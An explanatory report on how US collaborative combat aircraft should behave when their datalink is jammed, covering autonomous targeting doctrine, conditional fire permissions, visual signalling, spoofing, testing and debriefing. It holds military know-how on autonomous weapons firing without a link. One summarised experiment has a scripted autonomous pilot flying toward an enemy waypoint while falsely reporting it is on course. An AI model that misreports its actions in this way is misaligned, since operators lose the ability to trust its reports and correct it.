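US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision says that humans initiate actions in current practice, but it describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

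A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the passage on AI, which concerns the future. But human monitoring requires a communications link, so doctrine that relies on it would still have to cover what happens under jamming. B's case is also defensible only because a person made the decision before contact was lost, which would not be true of an attack the AI had initiated.

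Congress may set firmer terms. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a means for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The draft also urges the department to make the most of autonomous weapons. A strict reading of the manual control requirement would rule out any attack under jamming. But if the requirement applies only to the design, an aircraft that offers manual control whenever the link works would meet it.

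According to Just Security, governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for well over a decade but had not agreed on a binding ban as of July 2026, partly because they disagree on how to define the weapons.

### A permission that outlasts the link

Whether the aircraft should hold fire or carry on depends on which failure the planner would rather risk. If B needs the pilot to renew consent every minute, an enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, but if one approval lasts until 14:30, the pilot can't stop the attack after 14:20. Holding fire is the better default for a mobile target near a village, but carrying on may be better for an isolated bunker whose destruction other crews depend on.

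The pilot should deliberately give any permission to carry on, target by target, while the link still works. For the radar, that permission might include the following conditions, all of which B must meet before it fires.

1. The target is within 200 metres of the position the pilot approved.
2. The time is between 14:29 and 14:31.
3. B's satellite and inertial positions agree.
4. B's sensors have a clear view of the site and recognise the radar.
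5. B detects no people or vehicles near the target that were absent from the picture the pilot approved.

If any condition fails, B keeps its missiles and doesn't search for anything else. A run-time monitor can check the position and the time, but recognising a radar or detecting a bus depends on software that is harder to verify. The permission should also state whether its times refer to release or to impact. With a 90-second flight, a missile released at 14:31 arrives at 14:32:30, and the fighter and any friendly troops have to stay clear until then.

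B should record what its sensors saw and why it fired or held back. A dispute over Libya shows why. In 2021 a UN report said the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used there against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Just Security recounts that some analysts concluded the drone had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. Without a record of who selected each target and when, outsiders can't tell whether the machine attacked an approved target or one it found itself.

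The pilot needs instructions that match B's. A pilot who assumes that B has withdrawn might fly towards the radar at 14:30, or send another aircraft to attack it just as B's missile arrives. The planner also has to redraw B's route so that it can still reach the rendezvous by 14:35, or at least before its fuel limit at 14:37:30. When B arrives, the pilot may not know whether it has fired, and so has to treat it as still armed.

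## Visual signals that an autonomous aircraft can send and read

When aircraft B reaches the rendezvous without a datalink, the fighter pilot doesn't know whether it has fired, how much fuel it has left or whether anything has broken. B could signal some of this with its lights or the way it flies. Sending these signals is easy because B's software already controls the ailerons, rudder and lights. Reading a signal from the fighter is much harder because the software has to find the fighter in a camera image and distinguish a deliberate movement from ordinary flying.

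### What the aircraft can send

Several of the U.S. Air Force's standard formation signals are movements of the whole aircraft, so an aircraft without a cockpit can make them. Besides rocking its wings, a lead aircraft can dip one wing to call the formation into echelon, a slanting line, on that side. Swinging the nose from side to side means "loosen the formation", and a series of shallow climbs and dives means "go to tactical formation". Hand signals need a substitute, so B could flash a light instead of showing fingers to send the HEFOE fault code.

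An autopilot can repeat a movement almost exactly, so the briefing can specify the bank angle and the number of rolls in a wing rock, which the standard signal leaves open. For example, the aircraft might roll to 30 degrees one way, then 30 degrees the other, three times in six seconds. At 250 metres per second, a 30-degree bank turns the aircraft by only 1.3 degrees per second, and the opposite roll cancels the turn.

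Position is a slower signal but lasts longer. B could join on the fighter's left if B is healthy and on the right if B needs to return to base. A pilot looking at the instruments may miss a six-second wing rock but will still see B on the right a minute later.

*Robot Communication Via Motion* (Fulton, Edge and Sattar, 2018) compared the "body language" of a simulated underwater robot with flashing coloured lights, and concluded that movement was accurate, easy to learn and quick enough to use. But people may also see messages where there are none. *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication* (Grispino, Lyons and Nguyen, 2020) describes a user study in which participants watched small drones fly three formations and were open to reading intent into the motion. A pilot might also read intent into a CCA's corrections for turbulence, so its signals should look unlike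 anything it does in normal flight.

### How software would recognise a wing rock

For B to read a wing rock from the fighter, its software would have to work through these steps.

1. Detect the fighter in the camera image, starting from where the plan puts it.
2. Track it from frame to frame, without switching to another aircraft that crosses the view.
3. Estimate its roll in each frame from the tilt of its wings.
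4. Match the last few seconds of roll against a stored pattern, including the size, rate and number of rocks.
5. Check that the briefing allows this signal at this time and place.
6. Acknowledge it, then act.

In the third step, B has to subtract its own bank, which its inertial sensors measure. Otherwise a steady fighter would seem to rock whenever turbulence rolled B. The fourth step has to exclude turns, which also begin with a roll. A turning aircraft stays banked and changes heading, while a rocking one repeatedly rolls through wings-level.

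The viewing angle can cause a subtler mistake. A camera behind the fighter sees the wings as a tilting line and can tell which end is higher. B flies to the side of the fighter, so one wing points towards it, and a roll in either direction makes the wings look taller. Software that measured only their height would count two peaks for every full rock, and could mistake slow rocking ("close up") for rapid rocking ("attention").

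False alarms matter because real signals are rare. Suppose B checks for a wing rock once a second and wrongly detects one in 0.1% of its checks. Over a four-hour flight, it would make 14,400 checks and detect about 14 signals that nobody sent. If it checked only during a five-minute period set in the briefing, it would make 300 checks and average 0.3 false detections.

### The range of a camera

Each pixel of a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view covers 0.26 milliradians, slightly finer than normal eyesight, which resolves one arcminute (0.29 milliradians). An object's width in pixels is its actual width divided by its distance, then by 0.00026. When an aircraft rolls, the vertical extent of its wings grows by roughly the wingspan times the sine of the bank angle. The table gives the results for a 10-metre wingspan.

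| Distance | Wingspan | Change from a 30-degree roll | Change from a 10-degree roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 255 pixels | 127 pixels | 44 pixels |
| 1 km | 38 pixels | 19 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 5 km | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 40 km | 1 pixel | half a pixel | 0.2 pixels |

B might read a large, slow wing rock at 5 km in clear air, but would probably miss the shallow rocking that pilots use to get attention. A could not read either at 40 km. An F-22's wings are about a third wider than those in the table, which helps B a little and A hardly at all.

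The pilot can improve B's chances by moving closer. If the fighter angles towards B and closes the gap at 50 metres per second, it takes 80 seconds to get from 5 km to 1 km. The pilot has to allow for this time before any deadline, and B must not treat the approach as a collision threat and turn away.

A narrower lens would help A. With the same 4,000 pixels across six degrees, the fighter's wings would cover about 10 pixels at 40 km, and a 30-degree roll would change their height in the image by about five pixels. But the view would be only 4.2 km wide there, and a fighter crossing from the centre would leave it in about eight seconds. A would also have to find the fighter first, keep the lens pointed backwards at it, and see it through 40 km of haze.

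### Reading the hand signals of deck crews

The research closest to this problem concerns aircraft carriers, where directors in yellow shirts guide taxiing aircraft with standard arm signals. For *NATOPS Aircraft Handling Signals Database*, Song, Demirdjian and Davis at MIT filmed 20 people making each of 24 such signals 20 times. They used a closed room with constant light and kept the camera and the people in fixed positions, but still found recognizing the signals difficult.

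Their software estimated the positions of the elbows, wrists and hands in each frame. It examined overlapping sequences of about 60 frames, or three seconds, because deck crews don't pause between signals. For each sequence, it calculated the probability of each of the 24 signals, and it combined the results from several sequences before choosing a signal. According to MIT News' *Guiding robot planes with hand gestures*, it was right 76% of the time, which was too low for a flight deck. A CCA could use the same method to recognise a wing rock, but at 250 metres per second it would fly 750 metres during one three-second sequence.

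In the later *UAV-GESTURE* experiment, Perera, Law and Chahl (2019) filmed 13 aircraft-handling signals from a small drone hovering over a road in a wheat field. They chose signals that looked clearly different and that an untrained person could repeat. Standard recognition software identified the signals correctly 91.9% of the time, although the wind moved the drone and the performers were not trained signallers. The smaller, clearer set of signals probably explains part of the improvement over the MIT result, but the data and software also differed.

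The test method can change a gesture-recognition system's measured accuracy as much as flying the drone does. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) trained software to recognise seven hand signals for steering a small indoor drone, then measured its accuracy in four ways.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images held back from the same recording session | 99.7% |
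| Images from a session the software had not seen | 91.0% |
| Video from the drone on the ground | 78.3% |
| Video from the drone in flight | 85.0% |

The first figure is misleading because neighbouring frames of a continuous recording are almost identical, so the software had in effect already been trained on the test images. All four figures come from one operator, and accuracy would probably be lower with other people. A planner who reads that a CCA recognises a signal 99% of the time should ask whether the test used flights, pilots and weather that were not in the training data.

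Most of the flight errors came from "back", which was signalled with a plain fist. Three of the seven signals, including "back", were closed fists that differed only in whether the thumb or the little finger stuck out. The software recognised "back" in only 34% of frames and read most of the other frames as "left" or "right". When Salih and colleagues took a majority vote over each six-second signal, overall accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 90.5%, because the software tended to keep misreading the same pose.

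They also tried signalling "back" and "forward" by having the operator move a hand away from the camera or towards it. The software often read the hand's return as the opposite command, and two-thirds of the "back" signals also produced a false "forward". A wing dip has the same weakness, since the aircraft has to roll back to level and may overshoot. A complete wing rock avoids this problem because the signal includes both directions.

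The Navy has so far relied on people to read deck signals and steer the uncrewed aircraft. It tested deck handling with a prototype of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, aboard the carrier USS *George H.W. Bush* in December 2021. *Unmanned Carrier Aviation Demonstration Gives Glimpse of the Air Wing* (Waugh, 2022) describes how operators stood behind the yellow-shirted directors, read their normal hand signals and steered the aircraft with a hand-held control stick. When the aircraft taxied out of one operator's range, that operator passed control to the next.

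Vision Systems Design's *What You Should Know about the Design Certification of the MQ-25A Deck* (2026) reports that the control device includes a military radio and that its makers have obtained design certification for it. The MQ-25 therefore still needs a very short-range radio link on deck. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that the Navy and Boeing were preparing to send the MQ-25 itself to a carrier for the first time.

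No public account describes a CCA reading a wing rock, or any other visual signal from a crewed aircraft.

### Drones that signal by their flight path

*MoCom* (Zhang, Ho and Zhou, 2025) describes a code that small drones can use to signal to one another with four movements: up and down, left and right, and two curved paths. These stand for "start", "end", "1" and "0", so a drone can spell out a number such as a heading or a distance. The receiving drone uses an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks out moving objects well. The start and end symbols help the receiving drone separate a message from ordinary flight.

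In *Swarm sign language* (2026), Rey, Moras and colleagues describe the system that comes closest to what B would need. Its receiver first tracks the other drone's position and attitude. A decoder then identifies the movement the drone is making and the movement's size and orientation. They trained the decoder on ordinary flight paths as well as signals, so that it would learn to ignore ordinary flight, and tested it in simulation and with real drones.

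This work suggests that an aircraft could get around the pixel limit by signalling with its flight path, which can be much larger than the aircraft itself. A roll can't change the picture by more than the wingspan. If the fighter climbs 50 metres and descends again, it moves by 38 pixels in B's camera at 5 km, against four for a 30-degree roll. Even at 40 km it moves by about five pixels, although A would have to pick out a one-pixel aircraft against the sky. The manoeuvre is slow, taking about 20 seconds if flown gently, and it must stay within the fighter's altitude block.

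When a signal is meant for several aircraft, each sees it from a different position. *Waggle Dance Inspired Motion Communication for Multiple UAVs in MuJoCo* (2026) examines this in simulation, where several drones each decode one performer's movements and act without waiting for a common "go". Acting without a common "go" suits orders that each aircraft can carry out alone. For a joint action, the lead should signal a plan with a stated start time, so that an aircraft that decodes the message three seconds late still acts with the others.

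### Lights, night and cloud

A camera can detect a light at distances where it can't make out a wing rock, because a bright point smaller than a pixel still brightens that pixel. If the camera takes 25 frames a second and the lamp stays on or off for two frames per digit, the lamp can send a 16-digit binary code in 1.3 seconds. Brightness limits the range, since a lamp looks 64 times fainter at 40 km than at 5 km, even before haze weakens it.

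Some small drones already find one another this way. In the UVDAR system, each drone carries ultraviolet lamps and cameras with filters that block most visible light, so the lamps stand out. *FIMD* (2025) describes how each drone blinks its own sequence, which lets its neighbours identify it and estimate its position and attitude. *Bio-Inspired Compact Swarms of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles without Communication and External Localization* (2023) reports outdoor flights by swarms that used these lamps without radio messages or satellite positions. The drones were small and flew close together, so the flights don't show that the method would work for jets kilometres apart.

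At night, an ordinary camera can't see the wings but can see the position lights, red on the left wingtip and green on the right. From ahead, the line between them shows the roll. From the side, B would see only the nearer light, which a 30-degree roll moves by 2.5 metres, or about two pixels at 5 km. A formation that is trying to hide may have to switch these lights off. Infrared cameras can see a warm aircraft in the dark. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which an MQ-20 used infrared sensing, though the test concerned targeting, not signals.

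Thick cloud blocks visible, ultraviolet and infrared light, so every visual signal needs a plan that works without it. If B reaches the rendezvous in cloud, it should follow its fallback plan as if the fighter had never arrived.

### Laser links

An aircraft can also send data by laser, which is another kind of datalink. The pilot could use it to send B full orders and receive its fuel state, which rocking the wings cannot convey. In September 2022, two propeller aircraft exchanged navigation data, video and voice over a laser link at one gigabit per second, according to General Atomics' *Anti-Jam, LPI/LPD Solution Delivers Higher Data Rates* (2022). More recently, an Airbus aircraft made 31 connections of 6 to 14 minutes each with a satellite 36,000 km away. IO+'s *Airbus, TNO demonstrate secure laser link aircraft to satellite* (2026) reports that seven of the tests sent data at 2.6 gigabits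 per second without an error.

Lasers are attractive mainly because radio jamming doesn't affect them. An opponent outside the narrow beam would also find it extremely hard to detect or overhear, as *HAPS Communication Networks* (2025) explains. But a narrow beam is hard to aim. A beam that spreads by 0.1 milliradians is only 4 metres wide at 40 km, and A flies 250 metres every second. The two aircraft would have to connect before the radio failed, or search for each other along their briefed routes. A predictable fallback plan would make that search much shorter.

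Turbulence, haze and cloud can weaken a laser beam or cut it off (*Low-Altitude Agentic Networks for Optical Wireless Communication and Sensing*, 2026). In November 2026, India ordered a laser link between drones and ground stations, for delivery within 18 months. Amar Ujala's *बेअसर होंगे दुश्मन के जैमर* (2026) reports that the developers' main challenge will be keeping the beam on a drone that constantly changes direction. A CCA with a laser link would lose contact less often, but it would still need a lost-link timer and a fallback plan.

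### Signals from the wrong aircraft

A wing rock doesn't prove that the sender is friendly, because the standard meanings are public and an enemy pilot can use the same signal. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that obeyed an interceptor's "follow me" signal without further checks might follow an enemy fighter to an enemy runway.

An opponent can also attack the camera software. The heise online article *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* describes how researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used specially patterned umbrellas to deceive drones that follow people by camera. A painted or illuminated decoy might similarly confuse the software that finds the fighter.

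Checking the sender's identity helps, but it has drawbacks. Salih and colleagues' drone accepted hand signals only after it had recognised its operator's face. In flight, the check wrongly rejected the operator in 19.3% of frames, partly because they set a strict threshold, and it worked only between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They designed it to stop bystanders from taking control by accident, and it did not protect against deliberate deception. The check also confirmed only that the operator was in view, so the drone could accept a signal from somebody else's hand. A CCA could make the same mistake by recognising the fighter and then obeying a different aircraft beside it.

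The team can add a secret to the signal. If the briefing sets the number of wing rocks (two, three or four) and the side of the first roll, an opponent has a one-in-six chance of guessing the right version. This is weak protection, and anyone who sees the signal can copy it. A 16-bit light code has 65,536 versions, and if the valid code changes every minute according to a list loaded before take-off, a copied code soon becomes useless. Even then, a code shows only that the sender has the list, so the team must still limit what a signal can trigger.

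### A vocabulary of three signals

The safest vocabulary is small, with signals that differ in more than one way. *MoRSE* (2022) gives rescue workers five arm signals that differ clearly in both timing and movement. Robots that read one another's movements also need distinct signals. *Robotic Detection of a Human-Comprehensible Gestural Language for Underwater Multi-Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) notes that two underwater robot signals can share part of a movement, which makes them look alike when software analyzes only a short segment.

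The planner should also choose signals that B can read from its place in the formation. Swinging the nose would be a poor choice because, from the side, a 10-degree swing makes a 19-metre fuselage look only 30 centimetres shorter, or about one pixel at 1 km. The hypothetical team might use the following three signals.

| Fighter's signal | When B accepts it | What B does | Cost if B sees it by mistake |
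|---|---|---|---|
| Three slow wing rocks | Within 1 km of the fighter at point R, from 14:35 to 14:37:30 | Closes to 500 metres on the left and follows | B approaches a pilot who hasn't called it |
| Two 50-metre climbs and descents | Within 5 km, at any time before missile release | Makes its weapons safe for the rest of the flight | The team loses B's attack |
| The light code for that minute | Whenever B can see it | Flies home by the briefed northern route | The team loses B |

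Each signal either selects a plan that B already has or makes B more cautious. None gives B a target, permission to fire or a new area to enter, because a mistaken or faked signal could then kill someone. The second signal partly fills a gap in the weapons plan. If the briefing allows B to attack the radar at 14:30 without a link, a pilot who stays within 5 km can still use the signal to stop the attack. The signal takes 40 seconds and the software needs a few more to recognise it, so the pilot should start by 14:28 to leave time to repeat it. An enemy could fake the signal to protect the radar, but would have to put an aircraft close to B, in the fighter's expected position.

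B should acknowledge each signal by showing which one it read, for example with one, two or three flashes of a light. Rocking its wings in reply would be risky, since another CCA might mistake that for an order from the lead. B can then wait ten seconds before joining or going home, so that a pilot who sees the wrong number of flashes has time to repeat the signal. It should make its weapons safe immediately, because waiting would gain nothing.

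As with a radio order, the pilot should assume that B is still following its old plan until it visibly changes course. The pilot can't see whether B's weapons are safe, and so still has to keep clear of its line of fire after signalling B to make them safe.

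## Rehearsing and testing the plan before it is needed

A plan that looks sound can still fail because the pilot misremembers it, the software applies it differently, or two branches conflict in a way nobody checked. The team can look for these faults by talking the plan through, simulating every branch, cutting the link without warning in a simulator and then in flight, and afterwards comparing what the pilot thought was happening with the state the software recorded. The early stages are cheap, so they should catch most of the mistakes.

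### Asking people to predict

A better test of a briefing than asking "Any questions?" is to give the pilot a blank map and a case, such as "B loses the link at 14:22", and ask where B will be at 14:30 and 14:35. Everyone else who will fly near B also marks a map, without conferring. If the marks are far apart, the briefing was unclear, even if one of them is right.

Many people may need to take this test. In *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a panel at an Air & Space Forces Association conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen gave the example of a strike package of 150 aircraft, whose crews all have to trust that an autonomous aircraft will stay in its altitude block. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how the Air Force should use CCAs. He expects that dozens of people may deal with a single CCA in one day. Any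 of them could be in control when the link fails.

A simulator can supply the right answers. The one-page plan for aircraft A and B changes at 14:10, 14:25 and 14:35, so the planner should fail the link at seven different times, once in each of the four phases and once at each of the three boundaries. Each aircraft's link has four possible states: working, dead in both directions, or dead in one direction or the other. Two aircraft therefore have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, of which 15 include a failure, so covering the plan once takes 15 × 7 = 105 runs. A computer can do these overnight and repeat them with different winds. The runs will reveal collisions, missed times and fuel shortages, but not whether people have understood the plan, which has to be tested with the people themselves.

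### Cutting the link in the simulator

A pilot who knows that the link will drop at 14:20 will check A's position at 14:19 and seem better prepared than they would be in combat, so the instructor should keep the time of the failure secret. Some runs should have no failure, and others should include a planned radio silence, so that the pilot has to work out whether a silence is planned or the link has failed. The instructor can also restore the link for one second or deliver an order late.

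The instructor can freeze the simulation partway through, blank the displays and ask the pilot where each aircraft is, which plan it is flying and what it will do next. Researchers call this the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The team can compare the share of correct answers from one rehearsal to the next.

Some evidence supports including disruptions in rehearsals. Kim (2021), in *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, summarises a 2010 experiment by Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen that compared three ways of training teams. Teams whose trainers had repeatedly interrupted their usual coordination adapted best to new conditions, and teams that had drilled a fixed procedure adapted worst.

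Kim's own experiment, with 22 teams and simulated ground vehicles, had more mixed results. Some teams got detailed lists of each operator's tasks, while others got only a brief outline and had to work out the rest together. The teams with detailed lists had better shared awareness of artillery calls, but were no better at noticing unexpected disruptions. Detailed instructions are still worth having for a comm-out plan, since the team can't work out the rest together once the link is lost.

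### Thirty teams and a pretend autonomous pilot

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested how training prepares people for failures of an autonomous teammate. They recruited 60 people from Arizona State University and the surrounding area and formed 30 teams, each with a navigator and a photographer. The third member, the pilot of a simulated drone, was a researcher in another room who followed a script and was presented to the teams as a computer program.

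The team had to photograph targets on the ground, communicating by text chat. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the route restrictions, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

Ten teams received each kind of training:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
- Coordination training added a pilot that set a good example. It sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
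- Trust-calibration training lowered expectations. The researchers warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and let the team experience a slow reply.

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no faults and each of the others had two. In "autonomy failures" the pretend pilot went wrong, for example by misunderstanding messages. In the most serious case, a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy waypoint while telling the team that it was on course. The team had ten minutes to notice and report this. In "automation failures" the equipment went wrong. One was a seven-minute communication cut, during which the photographer had to send messages to the pilot through the navigator.

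In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the effect accounts for.

| Measure | Result | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming automation failures | No clear difference between kinds of training | 0.853 | – |
| Overcoming autonomy failures | Coordination training beat control | 0.024 | – |
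| Efficiency in photographing targets | Coordination training beat control | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Information volunteered, compared with information requested | Coordination training beat control | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| Trust in the pilot, from one question | Higher after the last mission with calibration training than with control | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| Trust in the pilot, from eight questions | No clear difference in how trust changed | 0.214 | 0.12 |

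The effect sizes compare all three groups, and those for trust measure how much its change over time differed between groups. The 0.24 was calculated from the article's F statistic. The article prints 0.07 for photographing targets, but its F statistic of 3.20, with 2 and 934 degrees of freedom, gives 0.007, so the printed figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. If so, training accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The p-value may also be too low, because the 934 comes from counting individual targets, while only 30 teams received training.

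Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's mistakes, but neither prediction held. They suggest that coordination training taught people to send routine information promptly, whereas an equipment failure required them to find an unusual route for it. A CCA team that may need to relay messages through B should therefore practise that relay.

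The calibration teams kept their trust in the pilot through several failures, but didn't overcome more of them than the control group did. A flight lead's confidence in a CCA is similarly weak evidence that the fallback plan will work.

The experiment differed in several ways from a complete loss of contact with a CCA. A person following a script played the autonomy, the task was reconnaissance, and the drone had no weapons. The communication cut blocked only one direction between two team members, and the third could still talk to both. The researchers acknowledge that, with ten teams in each group, the study could also have missed real effects. Its most useful result for a comm-out plan may be the habit of volunteering information early. If A reports its fuel and position without waiting for a request, the pilot has newer figures when the link drops.

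Later work with the same simulated drone complicates that advice. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* found that the best teams adjusted how they communicated to the severity of each failure. Requests for information were particularly important, so teams that habitually volunteer information still need to ask for what is missing. Another analysis, summarised alongside that study, used data from two experiments to measure how quickly each team's communications and controls reorganised after a failure. The timing was consistently related to how efficiently the team processed targets, but less consistently to whether it overcame the failure. All these teams could still talk, so the studies can't show how a pilot copes with complete silence.

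### Cutting the link to a real aircraft

The first live test can take place on the ground with the engine off. Engineers cut the link and use a cable to read which plan the aircraft has selected. This would catch a mismatch between the stored plan and the plan on the crew's screen, like the mismatch that led to the loss of an MQ-9 in May 2017.

Testers can interrupt communications in flight by having the aircraft's software discard incoming messages, switching off a radio, or jamming the link over a test range. Discarding messages is the safest method because testers can reverse it immediately, and it tests the lost-link timer and the fallback plan. It doesn't test how the radio behaves in heavy noise, when perhaps one message in ten gets through, or whether jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Testing those effects requires real jamming, and testers then have to protect other users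 of the same frequencies.

A safety officer will also want a separate link for taking back control. The mission software must not be able to use this link. If a message on the safety link restarted the lost-link timer, the test would no longer show what the aircraft does when it is cut off.

The team can begin with one aircraft in empty airspace, then add the second, and bring in the fighter last. By then the pilot should know the link may fail during the flight, but not when.

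### Which test flights lost communications

The clearest public example is Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the drones objectives at the start. The programme manager said the tests included scenarios in which both communications and GPS were "denied for extended periods", and the drones kept searching for and engaging targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly, against simulated air defences.

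At the final demonstration in February 2019, also at Yuma, six RQ-23 Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reports that they achieved their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

Communications were therefore denied in these tests, but DARPA doesn't explain how. Some data links must have stayed up, because the mission team followed the drones on a map and a test network supplied virtual threats for the real aircraft to react to. The 2018 account also describes the drones sharing information with "minimal communication", so they may have lost contact with their human commander but kept some contact with one another. A Tigershark has about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that CODE was meant for. At 25 metres per second, a drone that follows a mistaken course for ten seconds travels 250 metres, compared with 2.5 km for a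 CCA.

The Navy's flight of two BQM-177A target drones on 11 December 2025 was much faster, but there is no sign that anyone cut the link. NAVAIR quotes an official as calling it the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. An aircraft that is out of sight can still be within radio range, and a virtual F/A-18 was directing the drones. The flight showed that an operator didn't need to see the drones, which is necessary for comm-out operations but much easier than flying without a link.

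"Contested" and "degraded" can also mean several things. In April 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit finished an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme as USAF makes nearly $1 billion* reports that the exercise tested operational and logistics procedures for sustaining a CCA in contested environments, but does not mention a cut link. Defense Daily reports Shield AI's account of a 2025 flight in Norway in which an Airbus DT25 drone tracked another aircraft in "degraded environments", but does not specify what was degraded.

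An XQ-58A Valkyrie drone lost connectivity by accident after taking off with equipment to translate messages between an F-22 and an F-35. It could still fly semi-autonomously with the fighters, according to Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI*. It isn't clear whether the drone lost its command link or only the connection it was meant to provide between the fighters.

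The F-22 and F-35 teaming tests of 2026 used working links, and none of these accounts mentions anyone deliberately cutting a CCA's command link in flight, though the Air Force could have done so without announcing it. Its next large opportunity is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles, for the first large exercise with the Air Force's own CCAs. Emerald Flag usually concentrates on networks and command systems, so a link failure would be easy to include, but the Air Force has announced no plan for one.

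### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a fallback plan fails in a fraction p of link losses. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The table uses the exact formula because this approximation is inaccurate for small n.

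| Trials, all successful | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The CODE demonstration in February 2019 had four runs. Even if all four were faultless, they can't rule out a failure rate of one in two. Counting each of the six drones separately gives 24 trials and an upper bound of 12% on the failure rate, but drones that share software, weather and a test network are likely to fail together, so the trials aren't independent.

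Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but even a 1% rate may be too high. If jamming cut off eight CCAs at once and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 8%.

The result also holds only for the conditions of the test. The one-page plan has seven rows, so 300 trials spread evenly would give each row about 43, and the bound for any one row would be nearly 7%. Showing a rate below 1% for every row would take 2,100 trials. Three hundred daytime trials in clear weather do not establish a rate for night or cloud, and an opponent will look for conditions the team did not test.

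If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%. So they should decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Otherwise, they will be tempted to blame the wind when an aircraft reaches the rendezvous 40 seconds late, and to leave that trial out.

Nobody is likely to fly 2,100 sorties to test one plan, so most trials have to take place in simulation. Flights can then show how accurate the simulator is. At the AFA panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who was in charge of buying CCAs, said that two companies' mission software had behaved in flight as it had in the virtual environment, although his team was still learning how to account for winds and shear. This is encouraging, but he gave no figures. A planner should fly a few dozen sorties with the link cut and compare the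 aircraft's positions and times with the simulator's predictions before relying on thousands of simulated runs.

### Debriefing both sides

Jensen described how human pilots debrief by asking a wingman why until they find an error in perception, decision or execution. With an autonomous aircraft, they have to find the error in recorded data. After a comm-out rehearsal, they also need to know what the pilot believed each CCA was doing at the time, and pilots' memories change once they have seen what happened. The pilot should therefore state those beliefs aloud for the cockpit recorder during the flight, or write them down before anyone opens the CCA's log.

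The debriefing team can then line up the two accounts by the clock. In this invented rehearsal, the testers cut the link at 14:20.

| Time | What A recorded | What the pilot believed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:30 | Lost link declared, search continued | A had lost the link and was searching |
| 14:22 | Run-time monitor turned A back from the northern edge | A was searching |
| 14:26 | Third such turn, so A ended the search and flew home | A was searching |
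| 14:30 | A was 60 km along the southern route | A was just leaving the search area |

Aircraft A made no error of perception, decision or execution at 14:26. The planner had instructed it to return home after the monitor's third intervention, but nobody had put that rule on the pilot's page. The team might have recorded a success without the comparison, since A came home safely. The planner can now add the rule to the page and tell the pilot to keep clear of the southern route from the moment the link fails. Engineers should also find out why A kept heading for the northern edge.

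Finding such a sequence in raw data is slow. Jensen said that at early demonstrations, software engineers searched through code and results to explain what the autonomy had done, which would not work in an ordinary pilot debrief. His unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, on a tool called the Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine (ARCADE). It takes in pre-mission information and flight data, and pilots can then question it as if the CCA's pilot were in the room.

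ARCADE came from a research project whose developers had learned from an MQ-9 unit how much pilots rely on debriefs to improve teamwork. The laboratory delivered a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit in early July for user testing, and hopes the whole Air Force will eventually use it. The laboratory has published no figures for ARCADE's accuracy.

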